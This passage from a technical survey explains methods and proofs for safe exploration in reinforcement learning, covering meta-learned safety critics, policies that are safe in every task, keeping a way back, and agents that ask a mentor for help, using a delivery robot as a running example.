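where $a_p$ is the policy network's action. Suppose the policy proposes moving 0.08 to the right, towards a hazard, and the instinct network outputs $s=0.25$ and a movement of 0.1 to the left. The agent then moves 0.055 to the left.

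An evolutionary algorithm finds the instinct network's weights and the policy network's starting weights. Each generation has 480 candidates. Each candidate practises for 2,000 steps on each of four goals, then updates its policy network and makes a final attempt. Its score combines the reward from that attempt with a penalty of 10 for every hazardous step during practice, so evolution favours candidates that are safe while they learn. The best tenth become the parents of the next generation. One generation takes 3.84 million simulated steps.

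In the test, the agent starts in the middle of a square with four hazardous areas. It has eight range sensors that detect the hazards, but it can't see its goal. It explores for about 4,000 steps and then updates its policy network once. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions, and a distance score closer to zero is better.

| Agent | Hazard violations | Distance score |
|---|---|---|
| MLIN | 0.05 | −3.9 |
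| Evolved without an instinct network | 0.03 | −11.3 |
| MLIN with the instinct switched off | 8.6 | −8.2 |
| MLIN with a random policy network | 33.4 | −13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning from random weights | 75.9 | −13.3 |

Adaptation can't explain why MLIN had so few violations, because the policy network didn't change until exploration ended. The difference between 0.05 and 75.9 comes from how the two networks had already evolved. The instinct network more than halved the violations of a random policy, and the evolved policy had few violations even without the instinct network.

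Agents that evolved without an instinct network (second row) were as safe as those with one, but they could not consistently reach the goals. The instinct network's main benefit over ordinary meta-learning was therefore that it let agents learn the task without becoming less safe.

Grbic and Risi assume that the hazards are the same in every task. The agent also knew its own position, and the four test goals were the ones it had practised on during evolution. It could have memorized a map of the hazards, so the results don't show how the instinct would work if the hazards were moved.

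### Learning from other robots' accidents

An agent needs a different kind of preparation if the safe actions vary from task to task. For example, a robot with a failed motor may fall if it walks as it did before. Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *MESA* that an agent needs many examples of unsafe behaviour to judge risk accurately, but must act unsafely to produce them itself. They therefore use records from other environments, such as accident logs from earlier robots.

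MESA (Meta-learning for Safe Adaptation) has three phases:

1. A safety critic learns from the records to estimate the probability that an action will lead to a violation. MAML gives it starting weights from which a few corrections should make it accurate in a new environment.
2. The critic makes these corrections using a small set of data from the new environment. A recovery policy learns to choose the actions that the critic rates as least risky.
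3. The agent learns its job in the new environment. Whenever the estimated risk of its proposed action is above a threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead. The critic and the recovery policy continue to learn.

The critic's estimates are pessimistic at first because the records contain so many violations. They become less pessimistic as data on the agent's own behaviour accumulates.

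Luo and colleagues tested MESA in five simulated domains. Two involved driving around obstacles, and one involved balancing a pole longer than any in training. In the other two, HalfCheetah and Ant had to run with one joint unpowered. MESA reduced violations by up to half compared with earlier methods and learned the tasks about as well.

Multi-Task, one of the comparison methods, pooled the same records without preparing the critic to adapt quickly. It had only slightly more violations than MESA in the two driving domains. Luo and colleagues suggest that safe behaviour varied little between those environments, so a critic could do well without much adaptation. MESA was clearly safer with HalfCheetah and Ant, where the safe movements depend on which joint has failed. It was also safer than Multi-Task when HalfCheetah's joints kept 50 to 95 percent of their power, although the records contained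 only complete failures. When the tasks differed enough, preparing the critic to adapt therefore improved safety more than pooling the records alone.

The factor of two counts only violations in the third phase. The data for the second phase come from random actions in the new environment, and they contain many violations too:

| Domain | Steps of data from the new environment | Violations in those data |
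|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 100 | 15 |
| Navigation 2 | 200 | 36 |
| Pole balancing | 1,000 | 200 |
| HalfCheetah | 40,000 | 2,400 |
| Ant | 40,000 | 11,200 |

If these data already exist, using them does no further harm. But a robot that has to collect them itself will have thousands of accidents before the evaluation starts counting them. In HalfCheetah, MESA worked almost as well with 10,000 steps of data as with 40,000, but performance got worse with 5,000 or fewer. If violations were spread evenly through the data, 10,000 steps would still contain about 600 of them.

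Each episode in the third phase ends at the first violation, so the agent can use what it learns from that violation only in later episodes. MESA's results are therefore evidence for preparation and for adaptation across episodes, but they provide little evidence about adaptation within an episode.

### When a safe policy stays safe

Neither MLIN nor MESA has a proof that its knowledge will hold in a new task. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), Yang, Simão and colleagues prove when a policy's safety carries over. Their method first trains a "guide" to explore a controlled environment, observing costs but no task-specific reward. A "student" then learns the task in the real environment. In one version the guide's influence fades steadily, and in another the guide takes control whenever the student becomes unsafe.

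Any policy that is safe in the controlled environment is also safe in the real one if its actions have the same expected future costs in both environments and the real budget is at least as large as the controlled one. The rewards can be completely different. The delivery robot could therefore learn to avoid the glass in a room before anyone decides where to put the table. If someone then moves the glass, the expected costs no longer match and the theorem doesn't apply.

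### One policy that is safe in every task

Costs and physical conditions can differ between tasks without making a guarantee impossible, as long as at least one policy is safe in all of them. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, start from this assumption. They describe safety with a constraint value $V_c$, which must be at least zero. For the delivery robot, it could be the budget minus the expected cost. The assumption is that some policy $\pi$ has

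$$V_c^{M}(\pi)\ge\xi>0\quad\text{for every task } M,$$

where $\xi$ is a safety margin. If every room has a clear route along the wall, the policy of taking that route satisfies the assumption.

The two-lane corridor shows how the assumption can fail. Either lane may contain the glass, so a robot that always takes the same lane is unsafe in one of the two tasks. A robot that leaves the glass after its first contact has a cost of at most 1 in both tasks, and would be safe in both if the budget were above 1. However, this robot has to remember the contact, and Ni and Kamgarpour consider only policies that depend only on the current state. Within-episode adaptation could therefore help create a policy that is safe in every task, but their method doesn't use it that way.

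Before the agent enters the real task, it trains in a simulator:

1. It samples many tasks and keeps a smaller set of representatives. A new task should very probably be within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one of them. The distance is the largest difference between the two tasks in rewards, costs, starting positions or the effects of actions.
2. For each representative task, it finds a nearly optimal policy and records that policy's expected reward and constraint value.
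3. It finds one policy, $\pi_s$, that is safe in all the representative tasks.

A policy has similar constraint values in similar tasks, so $\pi_s$ should be safe in the new task too. The proof requires the representatives to be very close together. If each step counts 10 percent less than the one before and the margin is 0.5, $\varepsilon$ can be at most about 0.0003.

### Mixing in a more rewarding policy

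In the real task, the agent picks the recorded policy with the highest predicted reward as its candidate, $\pi_l$. It doesn't know whether the candidate is safe there, so it uses it only occasionally. Before each run, it chooses the candidate with probability $\alpha$ and $\pi_s$ otherwise, and then follows the chosen policy for the whole run. The expected constraint value is

$$V_c=(1-\alpha)\,V_c(\pi_s)+\alpha\,V_c(\pi_l).$$

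Suppose $\pi_s$ has a constraint value of 0.5. The candidate's could be as low as −10, the total if every step has the worst value of −1 and each counts 10 percent less than the one before. The mixture is certain to be safe only if

$$0.5\,(1-\alpha)-10\,\alpha\ge0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha\le\frac{0.5}{10.5}\approx 4.8\%.$$

The agent can therefore use the candidate in at most 4.8 percent of runs until it has more data. The limit would be 9.1 percent with a margin of 1, and with no margin the agent could never use the candidate.

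The agent can use the results of the mixed runs to raise this limit. Suppose it uses the candidate 4.8 percent of the time, and the results show with high confidence that the mixture's constraint value is at least 0.2. The candidate's own value must then be at least −5.8, because anything lower would pull the average below 0.2. The limit rises to $0.5/6.3$, or 7.9 percent. The candidate may still be unsafe on its own, but the agent no longer has to assume the worst case.

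Ni and Kamgarpour's rule is more cautious. Its first weight uses only half of the safe policy's predicted margin, which gives $0.25/10.25$, or 2.4 percent. If the representative tasks are close enough together, each later increase multiplies the odds of using the candidate by about 1.5. The table applies this rule to the delivery robot, with the wall route (return 6) as the safe policy and the shortcut (return 10) as the candidate. In this room, the shortcut turns out to be safe.

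| Increases so far | Runs that use the shortcut | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6.0 |
| 1 | 2.4% | 6.1 |
| 5 | 11% | 6.4 |
| 10 | 49% | 8.0 |
| 15 | 88% | 9.5 |
| 20 | 98% | 9.9 |

The robot meets the safety limit in every row, including the first, before it has learned anything about the room. The initial policy keeps the robot safe, and adapting recovers the reward that this policy gives up. A robot that never adapted would be just as safe, but its return would stay at 6.

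If the measured rewards or constraint values differ from the predictions by more than chance and training error can explain, the agent discards the candidate. It then returns to $\pi_s$ and starts again with the next most promising policy.

These increases can take a very long time. Before each one, the agent must complete at least

$$\frac{32\ln(4K/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^2\,v^2}$$

runs, where $K$ is the total number of runs planned, $\delta$ sets the accepted chance of error, $\gamma$ is the discount and $v$ is the mixture's predicted constraint value. With a million planned runs, $\delta=0.05$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $v=0.5$, the agent would follow the wall route about 233,000 times before its first attempt at the shortcut. If the candidate uses most of its cost budget, $v$ falls as the candidate's weight rises, and later increases take even longer. These numbers come from a worst-case proof, but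 they show how much evidence the guarantee can require.

### What the guarantee covers

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent uses while learning the new task is safe by the expected-cost standard. If the candidate policy has a weight of 2.4 percent, the robot follows it about once in 41 runs, and in that run it could hit glass at every step. The agent doesn't switch policies during a run, so a contact can affect only later runs, and all adaptation is across episodes.

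The guarantee holds with a probability of at least

$$1-26\,\delta-9\,\delta\ln C,$$

where $C$ is the smallest number of representatives that can cover all but a fraction $\delta$ of the tasks. With $\delta=0.001$ and $C=10$, the probability is 95.3 percent. The remaining risk includes the possibility that the new task is unlike any of the representatives, in which case even the first run might be unsafe. To reach this level of confidence, the training phase has to begin by sampling about 48 million tasks.

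The theorem also limits how many samples from the new task the agent needs to find a nearly optimal policy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number grows as

$$\frac{C}{\xi^{2}\,\varepsilon^{2}\,(1-\gamma)^{5}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the acceptable loss of reward, and $C$ also grows as $\xi$ and $\varepsilon$ shrink. Halving the safety margin therefore requires at least four times as many samples.

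A matching lower bound shows that, for some sets of tasks, no algorithm can guarantee a safe and nearly optimal policy with substantially fewer samples. The bound applies even to an algorithm that can test any action in any state and doesn't have to be safe while it learns. In these hardest cases, staying safe during learning therefore adds little to the number of samples required. The samples are needed to recover reward, since an agent that always follows $\pi_s$ needs none.

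This favourable result depends on having few representative tasks. Halving the distance between representatives roughly doubles their number if tasks differ in only one respect, such as how slippery the floor is, but multiplies it by about 32 if tasks differ in five independent respects. Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that prior training then offers little advantage over starting with a safe policy and learning from scratch.

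### A test in a 7 by 7 grid

Ni and Kamgarpour's experiment used a grid of 49 cells with a goal and unsafe regions in the third and fifth columns. Entering an unsafe cell had a cost of 10, and the expected discounted cost had to stay below 1.5. This limit is fairly lenient, because a visit at step 5 has a discounted cost of about 5.9 and the agent could therefore make one such visit in every four runs.

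The tasks differed only in how often a move went in a random direction, and the agent didn't know this rate. If random moves were rare, the best route was a shortcut up the fourth column, between the unsafe regions, but if they were common, it was a longer route around the edge. The researchers used the best policy for the task with the most random moves as the safe policy, because a policy that is safe there is also safe in every task with fewer.

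They compared their method with three others in ten tasks:

| Method | Uses earlier tasks while adapting | Starts from the same safe policy | Safe throughout the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and Kamgarpour's method | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Xu and Zhu's safe meta-reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DOPE+, which learns a model of the task | No | Yes | Yes |
| LB-SGD, which learns without a model | No | Yes | Yes |

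Ni and Kamgarpour's method lost about half as much reward while learning as the best of the other three. The four methods did not differ in safety, so the experiment shows that knowledge of earlier tasks can make safe learning more efficient, but not that adaptation reduced violations. A method that kept the initial policy would also have had a perfect safety record.

### Safe updates when the task is known

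The second method in that comparison, often called SafeMeta, barely improved from one episode to the next in Moeini and colleagues' tests. However, Xu and Zhu (2025) prove in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that it has "anytime safety", meaning that every policy the agent uses while adapting stays within the cost limits.

Like Ni and Kamgarpour, they begin with a policy that is safe in every task. Training chooses the one from which a single update produces the most reward on average. With one type of cost, that update has the form

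$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(f(s,a)+\tfrac{1}{\eta}\big[A_r(s,a)-u\,A_c(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

Here $f$ contains the initial policy's preferences, and $\eta$ limits how much the policy changes. The advantage $A_r$ is how much more reward an action brings than the policy's average action in the same state, and $A_c$ is the same comparison for cost. The multiplier $u$ sets the weight of cost relative to reward.

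Ni and Kamgarpour say that this guarantee assumes the test task is known. Xu and Zhu's presentation of the method supports this reading, because both advantages in the formula are those of the new task and the stated safety bound has no term for errors in estimating them. The tasks are new in that the agent did not train on them, but the update needs correct information about their rewards and costs.

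For example, suppose the delivery robot is equally likely to go left or right. Going right has a reward advantage of 0.5 and a cost advantage of 0.25, and going left has advantages of −0.5 and −0.25. With $\eta=1$ and $u=4$, the robot goes right 27 percent of the time after the update. If it hasn't yet found the glass on the right and estimates the same cost for both directions, it goes right 73 percent of the time. The same formula therefore makes the robot more likely to hit the glass when it lacks this information.

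The guarantee also involves a trade-off when the information is correct. If the initial policy must be strictly safe in every task, Xu and Zhu can show only that the adapted policy does nearly as well as the best policy that leaves part of the budget unused. If they relax this requirement by some amount, they can compare the adapted policy with the true optimum, but it may exceed the budget by up to that amount.

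The experiments covered three running robots and three collision-avoidance tasks. For HalfCheetah and Point-Circle, the plots show the highest cost in any test task after each update. This is stricter than averaging across tasks, because a safe task can't offset an unsafe one. The method also reduced computation time by up to 70 percent in training and 50 percent in testing.

### Why an average over tasks doesn't protect the first one

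An agent without a simulator may have to learn about danger from a sequence of real tasks. Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024) proved the first guarantees for this setting in *A CMDP-within-online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In each task, the agent starts from a policy based on earlier tasks and makes $M$ updates with a standard constrained algorithm, which increases reward while the cost limits are met and reduces cost when one is violated. After the task, the agent adjusts the starting policy for the next one.

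Their measure of safety is the average violation over $T$ tasks:

$$\bar R_c=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}[J_c(\hat\pi_t)]-d_t\Big)$$

Here $\hat\pi_t$ is the agent's policy at the end of task $t$, and $d_t$ is that task's budget. Suppose there are ten tasks with a budget of 5 each, and the final policies have expected costs of 14 in the first task and 4 in each of the others. The first is 9 over budget and the other nine are each 1 under, so the average violation is zero.

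Counting only the amounts over the limit, as SCARED's penalty does, would prevent this cancellation, but the average would still fall from 0.9 after ten tasks to 0.09 after a hundred, although the harm in the first task would be the same. The measure also leaves out everything that happens before the final policy. A robot could hit glass throughout its $M$ updates, end with a safe policy and have no recorded violation.

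Khattar and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, the average violation is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat D^{2}+\bar e+T^{-1/2}}{M}}.$$

Here $\bar e$ is the error, averaged over tasks, in the information that the agent carries from one task to the next. $\hat D$ measures how far the tasks' final policies are from the best shared starting policy, so it is zero if the same final policy works in every task. Even if $\hat D$ and the errors are zero, the bound for 10,000 tasks is only ten times smaller than the bound for one, given the same number of updates per task. If the tasks differ, $\hat D$ stays above zero however many tasks the agent has seen, and only more updates within each task can reduce its effect.

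The theory also requires the starting policy to give every action some minimum probability in every state, because the algorithm's guarantee fails if the best policy for a task uses an action that the starting policy never takes. With a minimum of 1 percent, a robot that spends 100 steps next to the glass has at least a 63 percent chance of moving onto it. An instinct network like Grbic and Risi's could suppress that action altogether, but the agent could then never discover that the action was safe in another room.

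In experiments with a slippery frozen lake and a swinging two-part arm, the method reached higher rewards and lower violations sooner than other ways of choosing a starting policy. It reached zero violations on the arm, where a policy from a single earlier task earned high rewards but failed to meet both cost limits. Experience of another task therefore didn't guarantee safety. Khattar and colleagues leave a general method with zero violations to future work.

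*All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* (2025) addresses how to stay safe throughout a sequence of tasks. It treats the choice of starting parameters as a reinforcement learning problem in which each task is a state and the parameters for the next task are the action. Learning across tasks can improve the starting policy for the second task. The first task has no earlier one before it, so the safety of its starting policy has to come from another source, such as a simulator or a person who already knows where the danger is.

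## Hazards that cannot be undone

Suppose the delivery robot works near an open stairwell, and driving over the edge destroys it. As in the two-lane corridor with fatal glass, adapting faster would not save the robot, because it can no longer use what the fall reveals about where the edge is. That information could still protect other robots if they share a table of mistakes like the one Shperberg and colleagues proposed, or it could prompt someone to put up a barrier.

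### How a small risk adds up

If each step carries a 1 percent risk of a fall and an episode has 200 steps, the chance of falling at some point is

$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 0.87.$$

If the robot learns enough in the first 50 steps to halve the risk for the rest of the episode, the chance is still

$$1-0.99^{50}\times 0.995^{150}\approx 0.71.$$

Even removing the risk completely after step 50 would leave a 39 percent chance of a fall. To keep the chance of a fall over the whole episode at 1 percent, the risk would have to average about 1 in 20,000 per step from the first step.

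The robot also learns very little from survival alone. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a risk per step of 1 percent and of 0.1 percent. Its chance of surviving 50 steps is 61 percent at the higher risk and 95 percent at the lower. By Bayes' rule, surviving them raises the probability of the lower risk only from 50 to 61 percent, and it still doesn't show where the edge is.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call the underlying difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. No method can guarantee a good result here, so every guarantee about irreversible hazards needs a further assumption. Ni and Kamgarpour, for example, assume that one policy is safe in every task. Other researchers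 assume that the agent can check for a way back, that similar places are similarly safe, or that someone can help.

### Keeping a way back

Many exploration methods assume that an agent can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. Every mistake is then recoverable. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most physical systems would break before they had explored much. They therefore allow an agent to use an exploration policy only if it could probably get home when someone recalls it at a random time $T$:

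$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\beta}\big[\Pr\nolimits_P(\text{reach } s_0 \text{ from } s_T \text{ by following } \pi_r)\big]\ \ge\ \delta$$

Here $\beta$ is the agent's belief about how its actions work, $P$ is one possibility drawn from that belief, $s_0$ is home, and $s_T$ is where the agent is when it is recalled. $\pi_r$ is the return policy, and $\delta$ is the required probability of getting back. For a helicopter, returning home means landing safely. A novice pilot follows a similar rule by lifting the helicopter slightly, landing it, and trying again a little higher.

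The condition applies to whole policies because marking individual states as safe or unsafe is not enough. Two policies may take the same action in the same state, but one then turns back while the other continues into a dead end. The agent also has to know a way back. Suppose the robot has two equally likely maps, and the route home goes left on one map and straight ahead on the other. A route exists in both cases, but if the wrong choice strands the robot, it has only an even chance of getting home.

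Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy meets the condition is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Their algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. It plans with the average of the possible dynamics and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. Any plan that meets the stricter condition also meets the original one, but the algorithm may reject some safe plans.

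The agent updates its belief and plans again after every step, so it adapts within the episode. In one test, it explored a grid of squares with different heights. It could drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, and it could see the heights of neighbouring squares. At first it avoided one move because it had not seen a way back. After observing more of the map, it identified the move as safe without having to try it.

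A second test simulated a rover exploring a 2 by 1 kilometre area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could measure heights from a distance, though less accurately the farther away they were. The table shows how much its uncertainty about the terrain fell, measured as entropy:

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
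| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Caution therefore improved exploration, but among the cautious rovers, those that took more risk learned more.

A 98 percent requirement applies to each plan separately, and the rover makes a new plan at every step, so the risk can accumulate. If each of 50 plans carried an independent 2 percent risk of stranding the rover, the total risk would be 64 percent. The requirement also protects only what the state describes. If the delivery robot's state includes its position but not whether a vase is intact, the robot can break the vase and still count as able to return.

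### Extending a safe area

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, prove a guarantee for the whole run. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, gives every state $s$ an unknown safety value $r(s)$, which must stay above a threshold $h$. The proof has four main assumptions:

- There are finitely many states, and the agent knows exactly where each action leads.
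- It starts in a set of states that it knows to be safe, and it can move between them without leaving the set.
- The safety value varies smoothly, changing by at most $L$ per unit of distance.
- The agent can measure the value where it is, with limited random error.

If its measurements show that the value at $s'$ is at least $l(s')$, then a state $s$ at distance $d(s,s')$ is safe whenever

$$l(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h.$$

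For example, suppose the delivery robot tips over on slopes steeper than 20 degrees, and the slope of the floor changes by at most 2 degrees per metre. If the slope where it stands is no more than 10 degrees, every spot within 5 metres is safe. The robot may go to such a spot if it can get there and back through other safe spots. Of the spots it may visit that might extend the safe area, it measures the one whose slope is most uncertain, then repeats the process.

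With probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is now the accepted chance of failure, the agent never enters an unsafe state. It also finds the whole area it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy, after a finite number of measurements. Because $\delta$ covers the whole run, the risk does not build up from step to step.

In a test on 120 by 70 metres of Martian terrain, SafeMDP explored over 80 percent of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without attempting an unsafe move. A version that did not check for a return route got stuck, and one without the safety threshold tried to cross the edge of a crater. But Turchetta and colleagues tuned the model to the terrain and used a less cautious confidence setting than the theorem requires, so the theorem's safety guarantee did not cover this test.

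The smoothness assumption does not hold for some ordinary hazards. A robot cannot infer from bare floor at one spot whether there is glass a centimetre away, because the danger changes abruptly. A stairwell poses the same problem if the robot measures only the floor under its wheels. If a sensor measures the distance to the edge, that value changes gradually as the robot approaches, so the method can use it.

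### Why guaranteed optimality is dangerous

SafeMDP never tests places that it can't show to be safe, so it may miss better ones. A more ambitious goal is asymptotic optimality, which requires the agent's expected future reward to approach the best achievable from its current position, in every environment that a computer could simulate. An agent that has fallen into a trap can meet this standard, because no policy could do better from there.

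*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves that, for an asymptotically optimal agent, with probability 1 any given event, such as the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible. The proof relies on the No Heaven assumption, under which the agent's expected future reward never approaches the maximum possible. An event becomes inaccessible if the agent stops getting recognizable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. The paper calls an agent incapacitated if it has lost even the ability to destroy itself, since this would be a great loss of capability for an advanced agent in the real world.

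The proof shows that such an agent has to try everything. Suppose it tries some course of action ten times, with poor results, and never tries it again. Another computable environment could match everything the agent has seen but give maximum reward forever after the eleventh attempt. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent has to try an eleventh time, and the same argument then applies to the twelfth. If each attempt has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows.

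An agent that adapts can keep disaster from becoming almost certain only if its risk falls fast enough. If the risk were 1 percent on the first step and halved after every step, the total risk would stay below 2 percent however long the agent ran. An asymptotically optimal agent can't reduce its risk this way while its actions can still lead to destruction, because it keeps returning to actions with at least a fixed chance of disaster.

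The theorem gives no timescale, so the destruction could be very far off. It also applies only to agents that must eventually succeed in every computable environment. SafeMDP gets around the problem by assuming that safety varies smoothly and avoiding places whose safety is uncertain. A Bayes-optimal agent may avoid it by ceasing to explore.

### Asking for help

The same paper proposes an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee keeps beliefs about its environment and the mentor's behavior, and it hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from watching. In the long run, it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and its probability of handing over control approaches zero.

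In a test on a 10 by 10 grid with permanent traps, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps. It earned more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. However, Mentee is not guaranteed to be safe when it acts alone, because it may generalize badly from what the mentor showed it.

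Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) model the risk of catastrophe directly in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They define $\mu_t(s,a)$ as the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$ if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The product of these probabilities over all $T$ steps is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. The agent can ask a mentor what to do, and it should do nearly as well as the mentor while asking on a shrinking share of steps.

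Their first theorem states that, in the worst case, any agent that asks the mentor for help on a share of steps that shrinks to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in a long enough run, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action. An answer in one section reveals nothing about the others, so the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds a small risk, and the agent makes enough of them that a catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

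Two assumptions make the problem solvable. The first, local generalization, is that advice for one situation also works in similar ones:

$$\big|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

Here $\pi^m(s)$ is the mentor's action in situation $s$. If the mentor tells the delivery robot to turn left at one spot near the stairwell, turning left at a spot a few centimetres away should be almost as safe as doing what the mentor would advise there. The second assumption is that the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Some classes also require that the situations not be too concentrated in a few places.

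The agent learns to predict the mentor's action and follows its prediction in familiar situations. It asks for help unless the mentor has already answered with the predicted action in a similar enough situation. As the planned length of the run increases, both the share of steps on which the agent asks for help and the total gap between the mentor's and the agent's chances of survival approach zero. This is within-episode adaptation because an answer can change the agent's next action. The agent never has to observe a catastrophe or a reward.

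In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend this to agents that must also earn reward in a single run without resets, where some mistakes are permanent. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. An agent that enters "Hell" therefore falls further behind the mentor at every later step, whereas asymptotic optimality would not penalize it. Under similar assumptions, the average loss per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question both approach zero. They describe this as possibly the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in such an environment.

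The amount of help required can still be very large. The bound on the number of questions grows as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants, a run of a million steps would allow about 32,000 questions if $n=1$, but about 530,000 if $n=10$, which is more than one for every two steps. The agent also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Since the standard is the mentor's performance, a mentor who drives into the stairwell would make the guarantee worthless.

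### Learning from smaller mistakes

Plaut and colleagues also note that people learn from bad experiences that are not catastrophic. For example, someone who recovers from serious food poisoning may be more careful afterwards. The paper's model does not include this kind of learning.

The value of adapting within an episode depends on how often near misses come before a disaster and how much the agent learns from them. Suppose that at each step the delivery robot has a 10 percent chance of slipping at the edge and recovering, and a 1 percent chance of falling. If it avoids the stairwell completely after its first slip, its chance of falling within 200 steps drops from 87 to 9 percent. If it only halves its risk of falling at each later step, the chance is still 65 percent. If slips are as rare as falls, the chance is 49 percent even when the robot avoids the stairwell completely after one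 slip, because a fall is as likely as a slip to come first.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor and starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations. In each round the agent either follows that policy or abstains, which earns nothing and teaches it nothing. Following the policy can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy's expected reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between situations and is positive in the most familiar one.

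The agent follows its policy only within a trusted region around that familiar situation, and only where its experience has not already shown the policy to be harmful. If $L=2$ and the agent is 3 units from the centre, the expected loss from one mistake is less than 6. The agent can tolerate such a mistake and can learn from the result to be careful in similar situations. The size of the region depends on the planned number of rounds and on how much loss is tolerable.

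If the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the agent's average loss per round, compared with always making the better choice, approaches zero. Liaw and Plaut also prove that caution is necessary. When very unfamiliar situations are common enough that their average distance from the centre is infinite, an agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. But if every situation's distance from the centre equals the number of rounds, no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that the average loss approaches zero.

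The rounds in this model are separate, so an action never changes which situation comes next. A catastrophe is a huge loss, but it can't leave the agent stuck in a bad situation. The theory therefore doesn't cover a robot that makes a turn that is harmless in itself but leads into a corridor it can't leave.

### Recognizing danger two steps ahead

The situation itself can also be a warning sign. In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) trained a classifier to recognize states where bad actions soon lead to harm. Their agent had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle that moved up and down.

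The agent first practised for 4,000 episodes in a 10 by 10 grid where collisions did no real harm. The researchers labelled a state as dangerous if a collision followed within two steps. The classifier learned to predict this label from the agent's direction, the obstacle's direction and the distance between them. It was right 92 percent of the time.

They then moved the agent to three new 15 by 15 grids, where it learned to reach the goal over 2,000 episodes. It normally chose its own actions, including random ones for exploration. When the classifier detected danger, a hand-written policy took over and either waited or moved out of the obstacle's path. The table shows the share of episodes that ended in a collision, averaged over 20 runs, for Q-learning and a related algorithm called SARSA:

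| Grid | Q-learning, ordinary exploration | Q-learning, with classifier | SARSA, ordinary exploration | SARSA, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.7% | 6.2% | 17.0% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 3.2% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 12.9% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 2.7% |

Collisions fell by 63 to 94 percent, and the agent reached the goal more often. However, the hand-written policy could make the agent stand still, which the ordinary agent couldn't do, so some of the improvement may come from this extra action. Giving the ordinary agent the same action would have made the comparison fairer.

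The classifier did not change in the new grids, so what it had learned about danger came from practice before the task. During an episode, it used only the agent's current observation. Its warning gave the agent time to avoid a collision, but a two-step warning would come too late for a car that enters a bend too fast.

The remaining collision rates would also be far too high if a collision destroyed the agent. At a constant 6.2 percent per episode, the agent would have a 96 percent chance of destruction within 50 episodes. Even at 0.9 percent, the lowest rate in the table, the chance would be 36 percent. Entezami and colleagues warn against relying on the method alone in highly sensitive areas such as medicine, because the classifier can miss dangerous states. They also acknowledge that the method requires a practice environment with similar dynamics, which may be impossible to build for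 many real tasks.

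## Adapting to the wrong signal or in an unfamiliar setting

Entezami and colleagues' agent practised in a grid where a program could detect every collision, then moved to grids that worked similarly. Fast adaptation usually depends on both feedback that reveals danger and learned habits that suit the new task. If delivery time is the only feedback the delivery robot gets, it may quickly settle on a route that scratches the floor. If it learned to recognize glass by a jolt, it may keep driving over glass that hardly jolts it.

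### Rules written from danger warnings

A language model can adapt by writing instructions for itself. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested whether models can discover hidden hazards this way. The method, EPO-Safe (Experiential Prompt Optimization for Safe Agents), leaves the model's weights fixed and works in rounds:

1. The model reads its current rules and plans several episodes.
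2. A simulator runs the plans and records the reward and any danger warnings.
3. The model reads these results, forms a theory about what was dangerous and rewrites its rules.

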